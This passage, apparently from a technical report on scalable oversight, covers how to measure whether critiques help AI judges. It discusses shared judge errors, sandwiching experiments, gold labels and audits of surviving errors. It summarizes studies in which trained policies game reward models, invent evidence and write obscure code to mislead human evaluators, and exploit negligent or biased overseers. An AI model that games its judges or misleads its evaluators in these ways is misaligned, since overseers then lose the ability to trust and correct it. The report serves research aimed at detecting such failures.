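Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the reference labels, because every good judge appears to err when the label is wrong. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge otherwise erred independently on 5% of items, their accuracy would be about 92% and their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many errors of their own that the test is weak evidence about the strongest models.

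Other measurements also show that judges share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges was worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different, cheaper kind of judge. Unanimous verdicts are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, which is a reason to be cautious about the majority votes that Zhang and colleagues used as gold labels.

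### Ensembles that share errors

Researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to prevent gaming by training against several reward models at once. Suppose each model's score for an output is the true reward, plus an error c shared by all the models, plus an error of its own. Averaging the scores largely cancels the individual errors but leaves c unchanged. Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal c either, because c drops out when one score is subtracted from another. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that policies can exploit a shared error only if it varies between responses to the same prompt.

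Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five reward models that either had separate pretraining runs (the initial training on large amounts of text) or shared one and differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n selection of summaries, outputs chosen by the separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the shared-pretraining ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

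But some kinds of gaming persisted with the diverse ensemble. When the researchers trained a chat assistant against it, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward measured factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy against the combined judgments of several language models, and the reward kept rising after accuracy on mathematics problems had begun to fall.

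Eisenstein and colleagues also compared two held-out evaluators: a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the training judges, and PaLM 2, a general-purpose model not trained on that data. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking. A larger evaluator can therefore overrate a policy if it was trained on the same examples as the training judge.

### Choosing a more independent judge

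The held-out judge should come from a different model family than the policy, the training judge and the critic. It also shouldn't have supplied labels or reasoning for training any of them, which the gold judge did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. These precautions reduce the most obvious sources of shared error, but some shared error will remain because even different companies' best models make correlated errors.

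Adding weaker judges can make a panel's errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). It makes more sense to use disagreement between strong and weak judges to choose outputs for human review than to count all the votes equally.

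Developers can also report each evaluator's results separately, as *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) does for two gold reward models and an AI judge. An average would hide the disagreement if one evaluator scored the policy trained with a critic higher and another scored the policy trained without it higher. Even if the evaluators agree, they could all be wrong in the same way.

Giving the held-out judge information that the other models lack is probably more effective than adding another model. In the summarizing example, a judge that checks each figure against the original report will catch an invented one, even if it sounds plausible to every model. A judge of code can run tests. But these checks cover only claims that a tool can verify, and the policy may shift to vaguer claims.

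Reference answers can help where no such tool exists. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that references written by frontier models made weaker judges substantially more accurate, and that human-written ones improved stronger judges too. Human-written references also avoid exposing a held-out judge to another model's blind spots. However, *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong responses even when given the right answer, which can lead to reward hacking.

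### Checking the judge on optimized outputs

People should check the held-out judge on outputs from late in training. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, checking it on ordinary answers would have revealed little, because ordinary models seldom invent a policy to avoid writing an essay. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to use current outputs. The researchers trained judges on mathematics answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all nine combinations of model and training method. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy in every case, so the drop didn't happen only because those answers were harder to judge.

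*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) checked its judge against human ratings. Its three authors rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from 11 models without knowing which model had written a response, how long that model had been trained or what score the judge had given. The judge's ratings agreed with theirs almost as well as theirs agreed with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, compared with 0.81). The judge seemed to rate responses as less harmful on average than they did, so they used it to track changes during training and not to measure the absolute level of harm.

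A small sample is enough to find a common exploit. If a tenth of the policy's outputs contain one, the chance that a random sample of 30 includes at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. Developers should also read the outputs that the held-out judge scores highest, since errors shared by both judges are likely to be concentrated there. Readers can still miss subtle errors in the outputs they read. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also applied its tests of AI judges to human judges and found that people evaluate complex work inconsistently.

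The check should cover several checkpoints from both the policy trained with a critic and the one trained without. If people and the held-out judge agree early in training but not later, developers should disregard the judge's scores from the point where agreement ends, even if those scores are still rising.

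## Gold labels and sandwiching experiments

Developers can depend less on held-out judges by testing a critic on tasks where they can learn the correct verdict later. During training, the judge works without that verdict, as it would on a task that nobody can check. An expert or an answer key then supplies gold labels for the trained policy's outputs, which show how many of the outputs the judge accepted were good.

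### The sandwiching design

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out an experimental design called sandwiching, based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The model is more capable at the task than the non-experts who supervise it, but less capable than the experts who check the result.

In their example, people without medical training try to make a language model give sound medical advice. They may prompt it, retrain it or use any kind of AI assistance, but they may not ask a clinician or consult the medical literature. Once they are convinced they have succeeded, the experts review the model's advice and compare it with that of a model trained under expert supervision. Researchers then improve the oversight method and try again. They want a method that non-experts can get right on the first attempt, because for some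 future systems there may be no experts to catch their mistakes.

To test a critic this way, developers need three policies trained from the same starting model: one with the unassisted judge, one with the assisted judge and one with gold labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (A − U) / (G − U),

where A, U and G are the true rewards of the policies trained with the assisted judge, the unassisted judge and gold labels, all measured on new tasks. If the three policies answer 68%, 50% and 80% of questions correctly, the PGR is 18/30, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the critic made no difference, 1 means that it was as good as having gold labels, and a negative value means that it did harm.

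PGR is unreliable when the gap is small. If training with gold labels reached only 53%, a 1.5-point gain from the critic would give a PGR of 0.5, even though the gain might be noise. Researchers also differ in which score they treat as zero. Some use the score of the untrained policy, which might be 40% here. The unassisted judge would then have a PGR of 0.25 and the assisted judge 0.70, so a reader who saw only the 0.70 would overestimate the critic's contribution.

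### Keeping gold labels away from the critic and judge

A sandwiching experiment imitates a situation in which nobody has the right answers. If gold labels influence the assisted judge, the experiment no longer shows what would happen in that situation. The most obvious way for them to influence the judge is through a critic trained on them. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic this way in a side experiment to see whether it could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

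Other leaks are less obvious. Bowman and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each question, to help them learn which ways of questioning the model worked. They acknowledge that this removed a major difficulty, since non-experts normally have to decide for themselves when a method is reliable enough to use. By contrast, in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert works with a model on a software requirements document, and the expert only assesses how well the finished document matches what the user wanted.

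Choosing between methods by their PGR is also a leak, for the same reason as choosing checkpoints by a held-out judge's scores. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes AI agents that searched for training methods with a high PGR. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine agents took part, all with access to an evaluation server. A search like this can find methods that fit one dataset's labels but generalize poorly, so Anthropic also tested the two best methods on datasets the agents hadn't seen. The Decoder reports that the results later vanished in production.

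### Why an assisted judge is not enough

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in their own experiment. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and published answers replaced the experts. The participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each QuALITY question. The model had 52 billion parameters and often made mistakes.

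| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With these accuracies in place of rewards in the PGR formula, assistance closed 63% of the gap between unassisted people and experts on QuALITY. It closed only 37% of the gap between the model's own best score and the experts. Bowman and colleagues argue that success without retraining is nearly as informative as success in the full design, because people could use the answers they obtain to train the model.

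That argument has two problems. First, the assistance may have worked for reasons that won't last. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer an MMLU question correctly if they had exchanged more than one turn with the model. This suggests that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's, though harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. That strategy beats both people alone and the model alone as long as people know things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Carro and colleagues' before-and-after comparison avoids the related problem of crediting a debate with what the judge already knew.

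Second, nobody had optimized the model against the people questioning it. Assistance can make a judge more accurate overall but worse at catching the model's own errors, which are the errors that training would reward. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on safety-related tasks. In one condition, an AI model split each task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The accuracy of three-person committees rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions the model got wrong when working alone.

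A second kind of assistance offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Here too, committees did worse on the questions that the model got wrong (20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help). They also became worse at recognizing unsafe plans written for AI agents, and their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. Shi and colleagues compared conditions but did not establish that assistance caused the differences, and neither kind of assistance was a critique.

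### People misled by a trained policy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a policy affects human judgment. They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who compared reward models. They used QuALITY, reduced to two answer choices per question, and APPS, a set of programming problems. Several people working without a time limit had established the right answers for QuALITY. An APPS program counted as correct if it passed all of its problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

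On QuALITY, the policy chose an answer and argued for it, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On APPS, they had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators, 35 people hired online and 10 engineering and computer science students, didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

The training rewards were cheaper substitutes for human ratings. For QuALITY, one reward model was trained on people's evaluations of arguments about its questions, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, the evaluators had similarly written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

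| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | False acceptances before training | False acceptances after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The researchers calculated false acceptances only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from the policy failing different questions. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

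The trained policies had become better at defending wrong answers. On QuALITY, they made up convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. On APPS, they wrote tangled programs that evaluators found hard to read. The evaluators therefore relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs could pass all of these. For one problem, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training.

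As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on the gold labels. Those policies became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the cause was the flawed rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common.

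Wen and colleagues did not include a critic in their experiment, but they call for testing critiques and debate on misleading errors like these. By late 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a critic and retrained the policy. Related work has mostly tested people on outputs that nobody optimized against the assistance. For example, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people evaluate critiques of critiques. Such critiques could help when a rater can't tell whether the original critique is accurate, a problem that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises about critique assistance in general.

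Repeating the experiment would require two policies, one trained on ratings from people who had read critiques and one trained on ratings from people who hadn't. Evaluators would then judge wrong answers from both policies, with and without critiques. Suppose critiques cut false acceptances from 65% to 35% on the policy trained without critiques, but only from 65% to 60% on the policy trained with them. The critic would have worked well on the first policy's errors, but the second policy would have learned to make errors that the critic misses, which evaluators could detect only by testing the critic on the second policy.

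### Training with a few expert judgments

In the strict version of sandwiching, experts see no outputs until the end. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) let experts judge a limited number of outputs during training and ask how few are enough. The experiment has no separate critic, but written expert feedback improves the judge, and the results show how much of that feedback is needed to keep the judge accurate while a policy trains against it.

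The experiments used two tasks that have no answer key. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the best first experiment to run on a proposed alignment research project, and Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed assessment of each output and scored it from 0 to 100. In both tasks, the training judge was the same model as the untrained policy.

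To find the maximum gain, Ye and Benton trained policies directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 judgments. Scores rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They stopped there because further training made the outputs all alike. They set PGR to 0 at the untrained policy and 1 at this maximum.

As a baseline, the researchers trained policies against the unmodified judge. The expert scored the policy every 50 to 100 steps, and training stopped once the score began to fall. The researchers used the checkpoint before the fall, so even the baseline depended on expert labels.

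| Training judge | PGR, stories | PGR, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 8% | 39% |
| With a rubric based on expert feedback | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| With expert-graded examples for each task | About 35% | No improvement |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's full assessments | 80–100% | 100% |

The rubrics needed 30 to 50 times fewer expert judgments than direct training, but on research plans they did no better than the unmodified judge. Fine-tuning closed the whole gap with three times fewer judgments for stories and ten times fewer for research plans. For stories, it still closed about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer. When the judge was trained to predict only the expert's numerical scores, overoptimization appeared within 200 steps of every update. A judge trained on the written feedback alone did as well as one trained on both.

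With rubrics and examples, the researchers used most of the expert's judgments to detect overoptimization and choose between versions of the judge. Each rubric for stories drew on only 10 graded outputs. The researchers chose among 20 candidate rubrics by comparing the rubrics' scores with the expert's on 800 outputs, and each check for overoptimization used another 100. A developer planning a test of critique assistance should therefore expect to use far more gold labels to measure the policy than to improve the critic.

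Rubrics also stopped working once the policy had adapted to the judge. After 350 steps, Ye and Benton collected new expert feedback and rewrote the rubric, but the judge still generally agreed with the expert less than it had at the start. Later rewrites did little more to raise the expert's score. Ye and Benton also found overoptimization hard to reverse, so they tried to catch it early.

Fine-tuning kept the judge useful across several updates. To see what the updates had added, the researchers restarted training from the original story-writing policy. Judges from the first, second and third rounds agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs from near the start of training. After several hundred steps, however, the later judges agreed with the expert more than the first-round judge did. Only the second- and third-round judges, which had learned from outputs of partly trained policies,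 fully recovered the gap. A critic tested only on the starting policy's outputs could fail the same way the first-round judge did.

Like Liu and colleagues' work, the experiment is weakened by using the same expert model to train the judge and grade the final policies. A PGR of 100% therefore means only that the expert scored a policy as highly as one trained directly on the expert's scores. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

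### What a gold label can miss

An answer key usually covers only the final answer. In Wen and colleagues' version of QuALITY, an output counted as correct if it chose the right one of two answers, even if it supported that choice with invented quotations. A policy that guessed would be right half the time. If a critic exposed invented quotations in an output with the right answer and the judge rejected it, that would count as a false rejection. Under this scoring, a critic that checks reasoning can look worse than one that ignores it.

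Reasoning can also contain the correct answer when the final answer is wrong. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) searched messages between AI agents for such cases, but an AI reader confirmed only 68.5% of those the search flagged, so even this limited check on reasoning was unreliable. In tests of critique assistance, it makes sense for experts to grade the reasoning in a sample of outputs separately from the answers.

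Reference answers can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues required only 90% label accuracy of the datasets they used. These errors matter more as a policy improves, because a larger share of its apparent mistakes are really correct answers. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 20% of incorrect ones, and 5% of the reference answers to a set of two-choice questions are wrong. If a policy answers half of 1,000 questions correctly, 500 of its answers disagree with the reference, but 25 of those are really correct. The judge accepts those 25 and 95 of the other 475, so the measured false-acceptance rate is 120/500, or 24%, instead of the true 20%.

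If the policy improves to 90% correct, the key marks 140 answers as wrong, and 45 of these are really right. The judge accepts all 45 and 19 of the other 95, so the measured rate is 64/140, or 46%. The rate has almost doubled, although the judge is no easier to fool. This effect can't easily explain Wen and colleagues' results, since correctness barely changed in their experiment and they compared the same questions before and after training. But developers should have experts recheck accepted answers that the key marks as wrong. *Wrong but Useful* used a cautious version of this check, changing the automatic verdict only when two readers who hadn't seen it both supported the change.

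Researchers choose tasks for these experiments partly because someone can check the answers. Bowman and colleagues point out that their model had to some extent already trained on multiple-choice questions, which are common on the web, while oversight matters most for tasks unlike those in training. A critic may also find it easier to object to a wrong number than to a bad plan. A high PGR on mathematics or multiple-choice questions is therefore only indirect evidence about tasks such as research planning.

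Partial labels can extend gold measurements to some tasks that no single expert can answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's accuracy from complementary labels, which rule out one wrong answer without identifying the right one. In the simplest case, each question has four options and the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong ones. If the system chose the ruled-out option 10% of the time, it would be wrong about 30% of the time, so its accuracy would be about 70%. The method still requires a list of possible answers, which open-ended tasks don't have.

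### Two gold measures for an agent's steps

When a judge approves an agent's work one step at a time, as in MONA, developers need gold measures of both the steps and the final result. A better evaluator can examine a sample of the steps and decide whether each was sound given what the agent knew at the time. Developers measure the final result by checking whether the whole episode achieved its goal.

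Suppose an agent moves a shop's customer records to a new server. In one episode, it deletes the old records without checking the copy. The copy happens to be complete, so the move succeeds, but an experienced engineer would reject that step. In another episode, the agent checks the copied records by two different methods and documents both checks, then runs out of time with half the records still to move. The move fails, even though the engineer might approve every step.

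Suppose developers train one policy without a critic and another with a critic that objects to risky steps, then run each on 100 moves.

| | Steps the engineer approves | Successful moves |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a critic | 70% | 60 |
| Trained with a critic | 90% | 45 |

Developers who looked only at steps would conclude that the critic worked, but if they looked only at outcomes, they would conclude that it did harm and miss that the agent had stopped deleting records recklessly. Both measures together show that the agent has probably swapped one fault for another. It now fills its time with safe checks that the critic never objects to, which reading some of the failed episodes would confirm.

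Outcomes also reveal problems that are hard to see in a sample of steps. If each step is sound with probability 0.98, and a single unsound step ruins the move, a move of 20 steps succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. An engineer who reviewed 50 random steps would expect to find only one unsound step.

The engineer should judge each step before learning how the episode ended, because a lucky outcome can make a reckless step look reasonable. The engineer should also consider how the step affects the agent's prospects. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier research that found that when people compare short stretches of behavior, their preferences follow regret, or how far the behavior fell short of the best available, more closely than the total reward collected during the stretch. By that standard, a third check of the same records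 is a poor step even if nothing goes wrong, because the agent could have used the time to move the rest.

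## Auditing which kinds of error survive

An expert who reads an agent's failed episodes may find that it has replaced reckless steps with pointless ones. An audit of surviving errors is a systematic way to find such changes. Evaluators label the flaws in outputs from two policies, one trained with a critic and one without, and developers compare how often each kind of flaw occurs. If the critic has displaced errors, some kinds will be more common in outputs from the policy trained with it.

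### The procedure

The two policies, again matched for starting model and amount of optimization, answer the same new prompts, and each policy's own training judge scores its answers. Developers then randomly sample accepted answers from each policy, because these contain the flaws that training rewards.

The evaluators need more time than the training judge had, or better information, such as the original reports behind a set of summaries. They shouldn't know which policy wrote an answer, so developers shuffle the two samples together. They also shouldn't see the critic's objections, because these would help them find the flaws the critic catches but not the ones it misses, making displacement harder to detect.

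McAleese and colleagues took similar precautions when contractors compared critiques of code. The contractors didn't know the source of any critique, and in the final evaluation nobody rated their own, because people had tended to overrate their own work. The contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned a specific known bug than on whether it was comprehensive. Evaluators in an audit will probably also be more consistent if they answer specific questions, such as whether each figure appears in the report.

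An answer can have several flaws. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which classifies exploits by AI agents, records every category that applies to a run and uses a fixed rule to choose a primary one. An audit can do the same, so that evaluators still record a less obvious flaw when a conspicuous one is present.

Suppose evaluators label 600 accepted summaries from each policy, with these invented results:

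| Flaw | Trained without a critic | Trained with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | 15% | 3% |
| Omitted caveat | 4% | 10% |
| Overconfident wording | 5% | 8% |
| Misattributed quotation | 2% | 5% |
| Other | 1% | 1% |
| At least one flaw | 24% | 23% |

The critic cut invented figures by four fifths, but omitted caveats and misattributed quotations more than doubled, so the total barely changed and hides both shifts. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly argue against collapsing different kinds of evidence about a model into a single safety score. A total also gives every flaw equal weight. Evaluators should rate severity too, because a missing caveat about a drug's side effects matters more than a quotation credited to the wrong person.

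Developers should also label a smaller sample of rejected answers. An assisted judge may reject many flawed answers that the policy keeps producing, and users will see those answers if the policy runs without the judge after training. These labels can reveal good answers that the judge rejected because of a critic's bad objection.

### Choosing the categories

The list should start with the errors that developers built the critic to catch, since a fall in these shows that the critic works as intended. It should also include errors the critic was not built to catch. For a critic that checks figures, these include missing information, faulty reasoning and answers to a slightly different question. *HARVE* (2026) is a useful model for legal writing. Its categories include citing fake cases, omitting part of a legal test, reversing the burden of proof, favoring the user's preferred outcome and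 dropping appropriate caveats.

Some changes show up in averages without being errors in any single answer. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. To test whether length and sycophancy are linked, they examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and prompt. A critic could also affect length indirectly, because an answer with fewer claims gives it less to criticize. A policy might therefore learn to write short, vague answers that contain no identifiable error.

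Errors in the critiques need their own categories. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to rate separately whether a critique missed a serious problem, contained a trivial complaint or described a problem that didn't exist. Evaluators can rate critiques this way in a separate round after labeling the answers, so that the critiques don't influence their search for flaws.

Finally, evaluators need an open category for flaws that fit nowhere else, with a short description of each. To check their automatic labels, Lyu and colleagues had two people classify a sample blind, including wrong answers that the judge had accepted but that matched none of the known patterns. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used a language model to propose distinctive features of outputs, then compared how common each was in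 two sets of training runs and corrected for the number of features tested. Developers who discover a new category this way should measure it on a fresh sample, because the outputs that suggested it will tend to exaggerate the difference.

### A word game with flawed overseers

The 2025 blog post *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment in which critiques fixed one flaw in a judge but not another. The task is a simplified version of the party game CodeNames. Each game has six good words and four bad words, and the policy, a language model with seven billion parameters, gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it picks a bad word. The true score is the number of good words it guesses.

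The judge, which the researchers call the overseer, estimates this score by comparing two words at a time to see which is more similar to the clue. A flawless overseer finds the bad word closest to the clue and counts the good words that are even closer. The researchers also programmed three flawed overseers. The lazy one skips two of the good words, so it sometimes underestimates the score. The negligent one skips two of the bad words, so it sometimes overestimates the score. The biased one considers every word but halves the similarity of two bad words, which also leads to overestimates.

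Suppose the clue is "river". Its similarity to the good words is 0.60 for bank, 0.55 for boat, 0.50 for fish, 0.35 for stone and 0.05 for the other two. Its similarity to the bad words is 0.58 for bridge and 0.15 for the others. The program guesses bank, then bridge, and stops, so the true score is 1. A negligent overseer that skips bridge and a biased overseer that lowers bridge's similarity to 0.29 both estimate a score of 4.

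In the version with critiques, the policy also lists the good words it expects the program to guess. A critic trained alongside it makes three objections, each claiming that the program will pick a certain bad word before one of the listed words. The overseer rejects the list if it finds at least one objection valid. In the example, the critic could object that bridge will come before boat. The negligent overseer, which would otherwise have skipped bridge, now only has to compare those two words, and it correctly upholds the objection (0.58 against 0.55). The biased overseer compares 0.29 with 0.55 and wrongly dismisses the objection. Critiques direct the overseer's attention to particular words without changing how it evaluates them.

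The researchers trained policies on the overseer's reward alone and tested them on 4,096 games:

| Assistance | Overseer | True score | Overseer's score | Overseer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flawless | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% |
| None | Lazy | 3.06 | 2.40 | 49% |
| None | Negligent | 2.78 | 4.22 | 43% |
| None | Biased | 2.69 | 4.26 | 41% |
| Critiques | Flawless, lazy or negligent | 2.95 | 0.78 | 91% |
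| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 1.90 | 72% |

The overseer's scores with and without critiques are on different scales. Without critiques, the score is an estimate of how many good words the program will guess. With critiques, it is the number of words the policy listed, or zero if the overseer rejects the list, so even a flawless overseer gives a much lower figure. The drop from 4.22 to 0.78 therefore doesn't measure a reduction in gaming. The accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable either, since a yes-or-no verdict is easier to get right than an exact count. The last two rows do share a scale, and the biased overseer gave its policy more than twice the score the other overseer gave, although the biased overseer's policy did worse.

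A second version of the experiment largely avoids the problem of scale. Instead of training a policy, the researchers drew a set of random clues, searched for the best word lists and objections for each, and kept the clue with the highest reward. A flawless overseer's score then equals the true score with or without critiques. At the setting closest to the trained models, the negligent overseer gave 4.16 for a true score of 2.16 without critiques. With critiques, its score and the true score were both 3.07. The biased overseer gave 4.20 for a true score of 2.24 without critiques, and 4.21 for 2.25 with them. A perfect critic therefore removed the effect of negligence but left the effect of bias almost unchanged.

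The result follows from how the researchers programmed the overseers. With critiques, the negligent overseer makes exactly the same comparisons as the flawless one, so their training runs were identical. The experiment therefore illustrates a mechanism and can't show how much of a human judge's error is negligence and how much is bias. Each flawed overseer was also either negligent or biased, while a real judge is probably both. In that case, critiques would stop the policy from exploiting overlooked problems but not underweighted ones, and errors could shift from one kind to the other, a possibility the experiment didn't test.

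For each surviving flaw, evaluators should record both what the flaw is and whether the critic mentioned it. Negligent and biased overseers accept the same visible flaw, a clue too close to a bad word, so labels that describe only the flaw would put both cases in one category. If the critic missed most of the surviving flaws, a better critic might help, but if it mentioned them and the judge dismissed the objections, the judge needs correcting.

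With critiques, the policy in the game also learned an unexpected strategy of listing either no words or all six. An audit that counted only bad words guessed too early would have missed this, but a reader with an open category could have noted it. Misleading critiques were harder to study in this game because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, the most damaging objection always names the bad word that really determines the score, so a critique can never be too persuasive. The researchers also rewarded the policy for fooling the overseer, to see how easily it could exploit each form of oversight.

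### Predicting which failures will grow

Auditing the trained policies requires training them first, which is expensive. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a way to predict from a starting policy's outputs which failures optimization will make more common. The "critic" in their title is a reward model, which this report calls a judge, and it doesn't write objections.

In their main task, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The judge, a reward model called Robometer, estimated the probability of success from video frames. The researchers used the simulator to sort the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures (the robot opened the upper drawer), and other failures (most of which made little progress). They then compared five training runs rewarded by Robometer with five rewarded by the simulator's measure of completion.

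| Reward | Change in successes | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| True completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. A developer who tracked only successes would have been satisfied with Robometer. The problem carried over to a real robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training with Robometer in simulation and 24.2% after.

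Robometer had also passed the usual test of accuracy. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's was 0.850 overall but only 0.539 when the failure was a wrong-object one, barely better than chance. The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Wrong-object failures made up about 17% of all failures, so the average is roughly

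0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85.

The judge's average accuracy included many easy failures, which hid its weakness on the kind of failure that training later amplified. A critic tested on average accuracy could pass for the same reason, so developers should report the assisted judge's accuracy separately for each category of error.

The prediction follows from the optimization formula in earlier sections. When optimization is weak, the formula implies that a category becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average for all the outputs it competes with. Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.61 and successes 0.64, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. Wrong-object failures therefore became more common along with successes, at the expense of other failures, even though they scored slightly lower than successes.

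The earlier example with two flaws behaves the same way. With the critic that exposes flaw A, the judge accepts 64% of outputs on average, but 80% of correct ones and 90% of those with flaw B. At β = 0.5, correct outputs rise from 60% to 71%, and outputs with flaw B rise from 15% to 22%. Correct outputs fall to the 35% calculated earlier only under much stronger optimization, at β = 0.05. An audit by category after light training would reveal the growth of flaw B while the higher share of correct outputs still made the training look successful.

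On a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block next to a decoy. The policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so the main alternative to stacking the decoy was stacking the correct cube. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the rewards for the two. In one arrangement, decoy stacks earned an average reward of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, and training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In two others, the rule predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero.

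The rule's predictions were correct for all nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward that the researchers tested with full training, and seven of the predictions were made in advance. Each check required between 120 and 512 labeled attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. Lyu and colleagues found something similar in their mathematics experiments, where they predicted slightly better which patterns the policy would exploit when they used the gap between the judge's acceptance rate for a pattern and its rate for all outputs.

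Nobody appears to have tested the rule with a critic that writes objections, but developers could try it by labeling the starting policy's outputs and averaging the assisted judge's reward for each category of error. Any category with an above-average reward deserves a larger sample in the later audit. The prediction may fail if the critic changes during training, and it can't cover errors the starting policy never makes. Under strong optimization, a category's highest-scoring outputs also matter more than its average. Developers also have to know which outputs compete with which, which may be less clear for written answers than for cubes.

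### How many outputs to label

Displaced errors may be rare at first, so a small audit can easily miss them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, developers need about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

labeled outputs from each policy. For a rise from 2% to 5%, this comes to about 590. A rise from 10% to 20% requires only about 200, but a rise from 0.5% to 1% requires about 4,700. For rare but serious errors, it makes more sense to search for examples deliberately, for instance among the outputs with the highest judge reward, than to estimate a rate from a random sample.

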